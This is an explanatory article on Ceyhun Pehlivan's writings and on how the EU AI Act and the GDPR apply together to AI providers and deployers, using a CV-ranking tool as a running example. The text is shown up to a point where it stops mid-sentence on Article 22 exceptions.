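# Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan on the EU AI Act and the GDPR

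## What has Ceyhun Pehlivan written about the AI Act and the GDPR?

Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan is a technology lawyer in Madrid who writes on European data-protection and AI law and has co-edited two books on the regulation of AI in Europe. The two main European Union regulations in that field are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The AI Act governs AI systems and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. The same software often falls under both. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is an AI system that processes the personal data in their applications.

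Pehlivan worked in data protection before turning to AI. After studying law in Geneva and spending six years at the law firm DLA Piper in Madrid, Pehlivan moved in 2016 to the headquarters of Philips, the Dutch health-technology company. According to Linklaters' profile *Ceyhun Pehlivan*, Pehlivan headed the data-protection team there and was responsible for bringing the whole group into line with the GDPR. From 2018 Pehlivan practised at Linklaters, an international law firm, and later led its technology practice in Madrid. IE University's *Ceyhun Pehlivan* lists a teaching post at IE Law School from 2019 and the founding editorship of the *Global Privacy Law Review*, a journal the publisher Wolters Kluwer launched in 2020. By June 2026 Pehlivan had left Linklaters and opened Cornerstone Counsel, a small Madrid firm that focuses on data protection, cybersecurity and AI regulation, according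 to Indigo's *Tech boutique Cornerstone Counsel launches in Madrid*.

### Two laws and four roles

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. Fazlioglu draws this contrast in *EU AI Act*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and notes that both laws take a risk-based approach in some form. Under the AI Act, duties increase with a system's risk, and the European Commission's overview *AI Act* sets out four levels. Nine practices, such as social scoring, are banned. High-risk systems, such as software for sorting CVs or scoring credit, face the most extensive requirements. A third group has lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the remaining systems have almost none.

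The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data whatever technology is used. Anyone who processes such data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 and must respect people's rights, such as the right to access their data or have it erased. A chatbot that the AI Act barely regulates can therefore be fully subject to the GDPR, while an AI safety component in a power grid can be high-risk under the AI Act but fall outside the GDPR because it handles no personal data.

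The two laws also divide responsibility differently. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional activity. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

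The AI Act's roles of provider and deployer do not correspond one to one with the GDPR's roles of controller and processor. Suppose a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to an employer. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer is normally also the controller of the applicants' data. If the software company hosts the tool and handles applications only on the employer's instructions, it is a processor for those applications. But it is a controller for any personal data it chose to train the tool on. One company can hold three of the four roles for a single product, with separate duties in each.

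Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data-protection law continues to apply to personal data processed in connection with the Act, which "shall not affect" the GDPR. Hullen, in *Leveraging GDPR compliance*, counts more than 30 mentions of the GDPR in the AI Act. Michael Will, who heads a Bavarian data-protection authority and helped negotiate the GDPR, was still worried about how well the two laws fit together. Simmons &amp; Simmons' *Fit or misfit* (2024), which sets out Will's concerns, contrasts Article 2(7) with the Act's permission to process data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

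The difficulty with such a clause is more general. Ordinarily, when two laws conflict, the later and more specific one prevails. A clause like Article 2(7) excludes that result. But as Wünschelbaum pointed out in *Without Prejudice to What?*, published in October 2026, it does not explain how both laws can apply to the same processing, and in practice that is the decisive question. Wünschelbaum, an adviser at the Hamburg data-protection authority, finds the answer in the GDPR's own open terms, such as "legitimate interest" and "legal obligation", which other laws can fill in. A newer law may do this in three ways:

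- It can create a legal obligation that serves as the lawful basis for the processing, as EU cybersecurity law does. The controller may then process only what the obligation requires.
- It can supply a value judgement for the weighing of interests. EU law on online platforms, for example, recognises the worth of research that needs platform data.
- It can narrow the choice of lawful bases. The EU's law on large digital "gatekeepers" requires consent before they combine certain personal data across their services.

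Wünschelbaum's test is to identify which of these functions a rule performs, check whether the rule meets the standard for that function, and then check whether the result respects the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The test seems workable, though all three examples come from other digital laws, and applying it to the AI Act means sorting that Act's duties one by one. A duty to keep logs, for instance, might justify storing personal data, but only within the scope of that duty. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, reached a compatible conclusion that each EU digital law is well targeted by itself, but that together the laws create significant complexity.

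### The writings, in order

Pehlivan discussed AI and privacy before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In an interview that Wolters Kluwer published shortly before the journal's launch, Pehlivan called the GDPR an "excellent piece of legislation" but thought that technology had already overtaken it by May 2018, when it began to apply. Pehlivan said that AI could take on the biases of the people who make it, that biased algorithms would need stringent legal solutions, and that large companies' investments might lead to monopolies. To reconcile innovation with privacy, Pehlivan favoured "privacy by design", which means building data protection into a technology from the first stage of research. Pehlivan thus wanted to keep the GDPR and regulate AI specifically, which is roughly what the EU later did, but did not discuss in the interview how two such laws would fit together.

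Between May 2023 and November 2024, Pehlivan and a Linklaters colleague, Elena Valín, wrote at least fifteen short posts on Spanish topics for Linklaters' technology blog, some with a third author. Six concern AI. One summarises guidance from the AEPD, Spain's data-protection authority, on the accuracy of training data. Three follow the creation of Spain's AI sandbox, a supervised environment for testing systems, and the other two cover the Spanish presidency of the EU Council and the founding of AESIA, the national AI agency. The posts are news for clients and a useful record of how Spanish institutions approached AI, but the positions in them are mostly those of the institutions.

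Pehlivan's main sole-authored text is "The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: An Introduction", a twelve-page article in the *Global Privacy Law Review*. Pehlivan (2024) wrote it after the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 but before the final wording was released, and relied on press releases and on public and some non-public reports of the deal. The published Act has since replaced the article as a source for the exact wording of any duty. The abstract mentions the GDPR once, as a precedent for worldwide influence, and the keywords include "High-Risk" and "ChatGPT" but nothing on data protection.

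In November 2024 came Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke's *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2024), a commentary on every article of the Act by more than eighty contributors. Here Pehlivan was chiefly an editor. The contents list assigns the articles closest to the GDPR to others:

| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Author of the commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Scope, including the clause on the GDPR | Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt |
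| 10 | Data for training and testing | Katerina Yordanova |
| 26 | Duties of deployers of high-risk systems | Daniel Gallagher |
| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Tünde Fülöp and Philipp Poindl |
| 59 | Reuse of personal data in sandboxes | Thomas Binder and Iris Eisenberger |
| 74 | Market surveillance | Laura Drechsler and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou |
| 77 | Powers of authorities that protect fundamental rights | Plixavra Vogiatzoglou and Laura Drechsler |
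| 86 | Right to an explanation of individual decisions | Maja Brkan and Hana Palcic Vilfan |
| 102 to 109 | Amendments to laws on aircraft, vehicles, ships and trains | Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan |
| 113 | Entry into force and dates of application | Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan |

A companion volume, Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke's *AI Governance and Liability in Europe*, followed in January 2025. Pehlivan's chapter has almost the same title as the 2024 article and again introduces the AI Act. In the next two chapters, which take up data protection, Quentin Schäfer covers competition law, data protection and intellectual property, and Boris Paal covers training AI with publicly available data under the GDPR. Pehlivan also commented on the last three articles of a proposed directive on AI liability, which deal with formalities such as its entry into force.

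Since then Pehlivan has written again about the AEPD, including posts on its fines and on data breaches. *Agentic AI and data protection* (February 2026) summarises the authority's guidance on AI that carries out tasks in several steps.

None of these works is about the relationship between the AI Act and the GDPR. The posts tend to cover one law without the other. Linklaters' *Spain establishes the EU's first AI supervisory agency* covers the AI Act, and the agentic AI post covers the GDPR. Pehlivan did speak on the subject in November 2025, at an online meeting for members of the American Chamber of Commerce in Romania. AmCham Romania's *#DataProtectionHour* (2025) announced the meeting as a discussion of "the interplay between the GDPR and AI".

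### Article 113 and the changed timetable

Article 113 is the provision Pehlivan covered in the Commentary that matters most to anyone who must comply with both laws. The AI Act became part of EU law when it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but under Article 113 its duties take effect later, on dates that differ by chapter and span several years.

Legislators have since moved several of those dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that they signed on 8 July 2026, attributes this mainly to delays in the technical standards that would show providers how to comply and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise and assess them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards organisations for the high-risk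 standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives most of the original dates. The table lists the main ones next to the dates now in the amended Act.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
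|---|---|---|
| General provisions and the first eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most remaining rules, including transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |
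| At least one AI sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also changed the application dates of the other AI Act articles Pehlivan covered, though only by days. Articles 102 to 109 would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus made them apply from its own entry into force, three days after its publication on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus has a larger effect on the chapter on Article 113. That chapter dates from 2024, so readers who want the current high-risk dates have to consult the amended text.

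The delay does not apply to the GDPR. The Omnibus amends the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery. A separate proposal, the general Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR, for example by raising the threshold for reporting data breaches, as Noerr noted in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*.

An employer that starts using a CV-ranking tool in December 2026 must comply with the GDPR from the first application it processes, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind it for another year. Those duties may never apply to that tool, because systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Under the GDPR, the employer needs a lawful basis for the processing and must tell applicants how it uses their data.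 If the processing is likely to put applicants at high risk, the employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment beforehand.

### A worldwide model?

In the 2024 abstract, Pehlivan compares the two laws only once, writing that the AI Act "is expected to become a model for AI governance worldwide", much as the GDPR influenced data-protection law outside Europe. Pehlivan does not say who expects this, but many people did in 2024. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw "significant potential" for a global benchmark, provided that the EU enforced the Act effectively, cooperated with other countries and kept up with the technology.

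The GDPR half of the comparison is sound. When the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in late 2025, Crowell & Moring warned clients in *EU AI Act, GDPR, and Digital Laws Changes Proposed* (2025) of a possible worldwide "ripple effect", because the GDPR had influenced many countries' laws and many companies had adopted its standards.

There is much less evidence that other countries have imitated the AI Act. The Act does apply to foreign companies that sell into the EU, and Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* stressed the consequences for them as early as 2024. But in July 2025, *The European Union A.I. Act 2024*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, still described only the Act's "potential to become a policy template". South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, also places extra duties on high-impact uses, but this similarity does not prove that its drafters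 copied the EU.

The Omnibus has made the prediction harder to defend. In the commentary *A Legal and Strategic Look*, the Turkish lawyer Canpolat describes the AI Act as the last in a series of EU laws, beginning with the GDPR, that embodied the "Brussels Effect", the EU's power to set standards for the world. Canpolat contrasts that decade with the proposals of November 2025. Raposo had already criticised the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes in the law that resulted from the proposals "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the EU had only given itself more time.

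Raposo criticises the quality of the Act, but other countries might still copy a law that its critics find too heavy. The delay is probably a greater obstacle to the Act's spread. Companies spread the GDPR partly by adopting its standards across their operations, but for high-risk AI there is so far one published standard and no binding duty. Foreign legislators also cannot yet see how the central part of the Act works in practice. Pehlivan's expectation may still come true, but as of December 2026 the Act's high-risk rules have not started to apply, whereas the GDPR has applied for more than eight years.

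## What must a company that builds an AI system do under both laws?

The provider of an AI system is also a controller under the GDPR for any personal data it chooses to train the system on. The maker of a CV-ranking tool will probably use personal data, but the maker of a system that finds cracks in turbine blades may never do so.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, expects companies to settle these roles before any processing starts. The board adds in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that the stages of developing and using a model may have different controllers, or several controllers who share responsibility.

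### Why Article 10 is not a lawful basis

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, and the provider must examine them for bias. Article 10 does not require the data sets to contain personal data, nor does it permit a provider to collect whatever personal data a good data set needs. Under Recital 63, the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides otherwise.

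Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which preserves the GDPR, now makes exceptions only for Article 4a, on detecting bias, and Article 59, on regulatory sandboxes. The company must therefore find a lawful basis in Article 6 GDPR for any other processing of personal data. It can hardly get consent from everyone named on millions of web pages, and it has no contract with them. That usually leaves "legitimate interests", which permits processing that a company needs for a lawful aim, unless people's rights outweigh that aim.

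### Training on public web pages

Suppose the CV-ranking company trains a language model on public web pages, including professional profiles, staff directories, news reports and forum posts. Information about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is public. The EDPB sets out three steps, and the company must pass and document all of them.

The first step is to identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. "Improving our AI" would probably be too vague. "Building a tool that matches work experience to job requirements" is closer to the board's examples, which include developing an assistant for users or a system to detect fraud. The board cites the AI Act's bans on manipulative practices among the rules that can make an interest unlawful, so a company that trained a model for a banned practice would fail the GDPR test at this step.

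Next, the company must show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it will serve the interest and that no less intrusive method would do so just as effectively. If a model trained without personal data would work, training with personal data is unnecessary. The amount of personal data matters too. A company that needs to learn how people describe their jobs may have good reason to collect professional profiles, but much less reason to collect posts from a forum about divorce.

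Finally, the company weighs its interest against those of the people concerned. The EDPB considers the kind of data, the scale of the collection, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. Someone who publishes a professional profile may expect recruiters to read it without expecting a software company to train a model on it. Mentioning the training in the company's privacy policy is not enough to show that people could reasonably expect it, especially if they have never heard of the company.

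If the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For web scraping, the board's examples include:

- leaving out particularly intrusive websites and pages that could put people at risk
- respecting files such as robots.txt, in which a site objects to automated collection
- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins
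- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights
- replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones.

People also keep their right to object, and the company must normally inform them that it holds their data. The GDPR makes an exception when informing people would take disproportionate effort, but the board insists that a company fully meet the exception's conditions.

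National guidance has made the test more concrete. Skadden's *CNIL Clarifies GDPR Basis for AI Training* (2025) reports that the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, wants the written assessment finished before training begins. If a company cannot easily remove someone's data from a trained model, the CNIL accepts alternatives, such as a filter that blocks the person's name in the output, as long as the company records its reasons.

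In a similar case, Meta announced in June 2024 that it would train a language model on its adult European users' data, then postponed the plan after objections from the Irish data-protection authority and others. The Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion that September, according to a court ruling published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop the training. According to Moos (2025), the court found on a summary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interests for adults' public Facebook and Instagram data.

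The decision is of limited help to the CV-ranking company because the court ruled in urgent proceedings and Meta was using data from its own services. Meta could contact its users directly, whereas a company that scrapes the web usually has no relationship with the people whose data it collects. The EDPB considers such a relationship relevant to whether the processing is necessary and to what people can expect.

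Pehlivan co-edited a 2025 book on AI governance that includes a 35-page chapter by Boris Paal on this problem, *AI-Training with Publicly Available Data in Accordance with the GDPR*.

### When a model is anonymous

A model trained on personal data does not always count as personal data itself. It stores numerical parameters rather than copies of web pages, but people can sometimes extract training data from it. The EDPB therefore asks authorities to examine each model rather than apply a general rule.

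A model is anonymous if the likelihood of obtaining the personal data of anyone in its training data is insignificant, whether someone extracts the data directly from the model or gets them through a query, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A public model may therefore need tougher testing than one that only employees can access. Testing a model against known attacks shows only that it resists those attacks. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

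If the company trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, but it does apply to any new personal data that users enter. If personal data remain in the model, an authority can order the company to erase some or all of the data set, or even the model itself, if that is proportionate. A business that deploys someone else's model must also make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The CV-ranking company would have to do this if it bought a model instead of training one.

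The board's approach is demanding, but it lets a company that trained a model unlawfully keep using the model once it has been anonymised. This leaves fines and orders against the original training as the main deterrent.

### Accurate data and good data

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 10 of the AI Act requires good data sets. *Spanish guidance on AI: data accuracy is key*, a June 2023 post by Pehlivan and Elena Valín on the AEPD's guidance, concerns the GDPR. Its title sums up the authority's message as the two lawyers presented it to clients.

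The guidance was probably the AEPD's *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the accuracy principle, although that post stresses the data people enter when they use a system. In its example, a family took their critically ill grandmother to hospital, where a clerk asked whether she was dependent on them. They said yes, because she lived with them, and the triage algorithm assigned her to palliative care. The question was meant to establish whether she was disabled, which she was not. Better training data would not have prevented the mistake. The AEPD concludes that designers must define each input precisely and make sure the people who supply it understand the question.

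In July 2026 the AEPD separated accuracy from data quality. Its *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data* explains that quality is broader because it also covers non-personal data and requirements from outside the GDPR. Accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the processing and does not always require every value to be true.

Two of the note's examples show the difference. In the first, a table lists eight employees, seven of them men. Every entry may be correct, but the table is a poor basis for estimates about both sexes. In the second, some salaries are missing and an analyst fills the gaps with averages. The new figures may be false for the individuals, yet the table can still be accurate enough for a statistical purpose. The AEPD is stricter where the result affects a particular person. An outdated job title may do little harm in a data set about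 typical careers, but an applicant could miss out on an interview because of one in their own file.

The note sets a lower and an upper limit on the personal data a developer may use. Data that are too poor for the purpose cannot be "necessary", so the company may examine them only as much as it needs to judge their quality. The company breaches the GDPR's rule on data minimisation if it processes data that are more detailed or more recent than the purpose requires. The AI Act's requirement for representative data therefore does not justify collecting everything that might help.

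This reading fits the GDPR's wording, which ties accuracy to the purposes of the processing. But it is one national authority's view, and the AEPD itself observes that many people in Spain still hold an older view, from a 1999 Spanish law that required data to reflect a person's current situation truthfully, whatever the purpose.

### Sensitive data and the search for bias

The two laws conflict most sharply over special-category data, such as information on health, ethnic origin or religion. Article 9 GDPR forbids processing this data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

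This is already a problem for companies that scrape the web, which can pass the three-step test and still break the GDPR. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole data set if it contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated out at the time of collection. The ban does not cover data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but they must have intended to do so and shown it by a clear act. A forum post about a neighbour's illness would not qualify. The EDPB mentions these rulings in Opinion 28/2024 but leaves Article 9 out of its analysis. The Cologne court found no breach of Article 9 in its Meta case, though again only on a summary review.

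With bias, the difficulty is that the company needs sensitive data. To find out whether its tool ranks applicants of one ethnic origin lower than others, the CV-ranking company has to know the origin of at least some of the people in its tests. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to meet six conditions:

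- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
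- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's GDPR records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted Article 10(5) and moved its permission to process sensitive data to a new Article 4a. The six conditions are the same, but the permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They too may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only to address bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

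Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the matching change in Article 2(7), which now refers to Article 4a. The permission, which used to belong to the postponed high-risk rules, also takes effect sooner. As IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies.

Michael Will's worry about how the two laws fit together concerned this permission. The legislators answer in recital 9 of the Omnibus that the GDPR leaves room for it. Article 9(2)(g) GDPR lets EU law permit the processing of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, and the legislators count detecting and correcting bias as such an interest because it protects people from discrimination.

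That deals with Article 9, but the company probably still needs a lawful basis under Article 6, since the conditions in Article 4a apply in addition to the GDPR. Wünschelbaum's distinction between the functions of a rule helps here. Once the high-risk duties apply, the provider of a CV-ranking tool must look for bias, and could argue that this legal obligation is its lawful basis. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for the companies it newly covers, so they would normally have to rely on legitimate interests, as would the CV-ranking provider until December 2027.

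In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text largely follows that advice. Spain's AI agency had already taken a similar position on the old Article 10(5). Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides* reports that the agency expects companies to anonymise the data by default and to use pseudonymised data only if anonymising would significantly reduce the accuracy of the bias check.

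The conditions could still hinder good testing. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep an outside auditor from seeing the data. The duty to delete the data after correcting the bias could also prevent a company from repeating the same test when it updates the system.

### Sandboxes and the declaration of conformity

Article 59, the other exception in Article 2(7), allows a participant in a regulatory sandbox to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as public health, energy or transport, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The participant must isolate the data, delete them afterwards and make sure the testing leads to no decisions about the people concerned. An ordinary CV-ranking tool would probably not qualify.

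Pehlivan and Valín covered the Spanish sandbox for the Linklaters blog, reporting on the draft decree in June 2023, the opening of pre-registration in October and the adoption of the final decree in November. According to Mondaq, that decree, Royal Decree 817/2023, created an environment for testing compliance with the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. Companies that joined then could not rely on Article 59 of the Act, which did not yet exist, and needed an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR for any personal data they used.

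Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also sign an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 of the AI Act. If the system processes personal data, Annex V requires the declaration to state that the system complies with the GDPR. The Omnibus did not change either provision, but no declarations are due until the high-risk rules apply.

The required statement is awkward because the GDPR regulates processing, and a system's compliance depends partly on what the customer does with it. An employer could buy a carefully built CV-ranking tool and feed it data that the employer has no right to use. The provider can sensibly vouch for how it trained the system and for a design that makes lawful use possible. The statement does not bind a data-protection authority, but a false one could get the provider into trouble under both laws.

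### Proposed changes and Korff's criticism

The Commission's separate proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend the GDPR would add an Article 88c on legitimate interests as a basis for AI training. In their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for this article. According to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they asked that any such article at least clarify the balancing test and the right to object, and require more transparency. *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, a report for the German federation of consumer organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband), found serious defects in the draft.

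Article 88c would add little for a company that can already pass the three-step test. Another part of the proposal could matter more because it would allow incidental or leftover sensitive data when developing and operating AI, addressing the problem that Opinion 28/2024 left open. The proposal was still under negotiation in November 2026, so developers cannot rely on either change.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, thinks that the law on training data is already too permissive in places. Korff had told the EDPB in a 2024 consultation that its draft guidance on legitimate interests was not clear enough about sensitive data, including data scraped from the internet to train AI (Korff (2024) devoted a section to the subject). A longer critique followed in October 2026. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary by the Swedish law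 firm that commissioned it, gives these main conclusions:

- The GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, already sets strict limits on automated decisions by AI.
- The AI Act adds useful limits, but its exemptions for research and for testing before a product reaches the market are unjustified.
- The exceptions in Article 10 weaken the rules on sensitive data and on reuse for new purposes where people need those rules most.
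- Changing the GDPR's definition of personal data would fundamentally undermine data protection. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of that proposal but warns that attempts to revive it continue.

Judith Arnal takes a nearly opposite view in *AI at risk in the EU*, written before Korff's paper. Arnal blames the way authorities apply the GDPR, more than its text, for holding back AI in Europe. This argument is about innovation and does not address Korff's concern for the people the data describes. Recital 9 of the Omnibus comes closer to addressing it, because a company that is not allowed to record ethnic origin will struggle to prove that its system treats ethnic groups equally.

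The recital's argument on bias detection is more convincing as long as authorities enforce the six conditions, although the move to Article 4a gives authorities many more companies to monitor. Korff's objection to the exemptions for research and testing is stronger for the AI Act's own safeguards than for data protection, because the GDPR still applies when a company trains an unreleased model on personal data.

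## What must an organisation that uses an AI system do, and when may the system decide alone?

Suppose an employer buys a tool for ranking job applicants in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to such tools. The employer has duties as a deployer under the AI Act and as a controller under the GDPR. The table lists the main ones side by side.

| Matter | Duty as deployer (Article 26 AI Act) | Duty as controller (GDPR) |
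|---|---|---|
| Informing applicants | Tell them that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them | Tell them the purpose, lawful basis, recipients, storage period, their rights and any solely automated decisions |
| Human oversight | Assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Offer human intervention where Article 22 allows a solely automated decision |
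| Data fed into the tool | Make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the employer controls them | Keep them accurate and limited to what the purpose requires |
| Records | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise | Keep a record of its processing, and delete personal data it no longer needs |
| Problems | Stop using the tool if it may pose a risk, and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority | Report a data breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |

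The employer must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If it will use the tool on its own staff, for example when they apply for internal vacancies, it must first inform them and their representatives.

One notice to applicants can satisfy both laws. Oversight differs more, because the AI Act requires it even when a recruiter makes every decision.

Graux and colleagues argue that people have rights to access, correct or erase their data but cannot practically exercise them once the data are in a model's parameters or in logs that the AI Act requires. This seems too pessimistic for the employer's logs. Data-protection law takes precedence over the log-keeping duty in Article 26(6) of the AI Act, and the GDPR lets a controller refuse erasure while a legal obligation requires it to keep the data. After the required period, the employer needs another reason to keep an applicant's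 entries. The objection is stronger for data inside the model, because an employer usually cannot change the model.

### Two impact assessments

Both laws require some organisations to assess risks in advance, but the two assessments have different triggers.

| | Data protection impact assessment (Article 35 GDPR) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller | Public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or to price life or health insurance |
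| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk | First use of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
| Content | The processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks to people and the measures against them | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm and how, human oversight, and what happens if something goes wrong |
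| Role of the authority | The controller consults the data-protection authority if a high risk would remain | The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results |

An ordinary private employer therefore needs only the data protection impact assessment. Article 35(3) GDPR expressly requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects. The decisions need not be fully automated, so the employer cannot avoid the assessment by having a recruiter make the final choice. A public hospital that bought the same tool would need both assessments.

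Two provisions of the AI Act link them. Under Article 26(9), the deployer uses the information supplied with the system for its data protection impact assessment. For instance, if the instructions state that the tool is less reliable for applicants with career breaks, the employer has to deal with that risk. Article 27(4) applies to organisations such as the hospital. If the hospital's data protection impact assessment already meets a requirement of Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment complements it, so the hospital can build on the work it has already done.

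In their October 2025 study for the European Parliament, Graux and colleagues still found that an organisation may have to answer closely related questions twice, under different procedures and for different authorities. The two laws also use "high risk" differently. Under the GDPR it depends on how likely and how severe the harm is in a particular case, whereas under the AI Act it applies to categories of system, whatever the risk of a given deployment. Graux and colleagues point out that the Act never settled whether a high-risk classification automatically triggers a data protection impact assessment, a question that researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies had raised in 2022.

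The study also gives a recruitment example, in which a provider sells a tool to a public employer and later issues an update that materially changes it. The provider must revisit its own conformity assessment, but Graux and colleagues find it unclear whether and when the employer must redo its two assessments, since it did not make the change and may not understand it. In principle, both laws specify when the employer must act. Article 35(11) GDPR requires a review when the risk changes, and Article 27(2) of the AI Act requires an update when the information is out of date. The practical problem is finding out about the change, which the employer could solve with a purchase contract that requires the provider to notify it.

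In the short term, the study recommends that the EDPB and the Commission's AI Office issue joint guidance with standard templates, and that authorities promote mutual recognition of the assessments. Joint guidelines on the two laws are now planned. In the medium term, it suggests simplifying deployers' duties through a scheme modelled on "block exemptions" in competition law. Deployers would be exempt from some duties for standard uses of a system if they took set precautions.

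Templates look like a better remedy than a broad exemption when a thousand employers with the same tool would repeat much of the same work. The risk also depends on the jobs, the applicants and how far recruiters rely on the ranking. The study warns that harmonisation could blur the different protective purposes of the two laws. It also criticises the AI Act for requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment from too few organisations, and a broad exemption would leave out even more.

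### When the tool may reject an applicant

Article 22 GDPR restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a negative score for a loan applicant, and the bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, since the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 of the GDPR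 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it.

If 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter opens only the 20 files that a ranking tool puts at the top, the tool alone has in effect rejected the other 480. Having a recruiter approve every result unread does little to change this. To stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the employer needs someone with the time and authority to depart from the ranking to actually consider the applications.

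The effect on applicants is probably significant enough. Recital 71 GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

A solely automated decision is still lawful under one of three exceptions:

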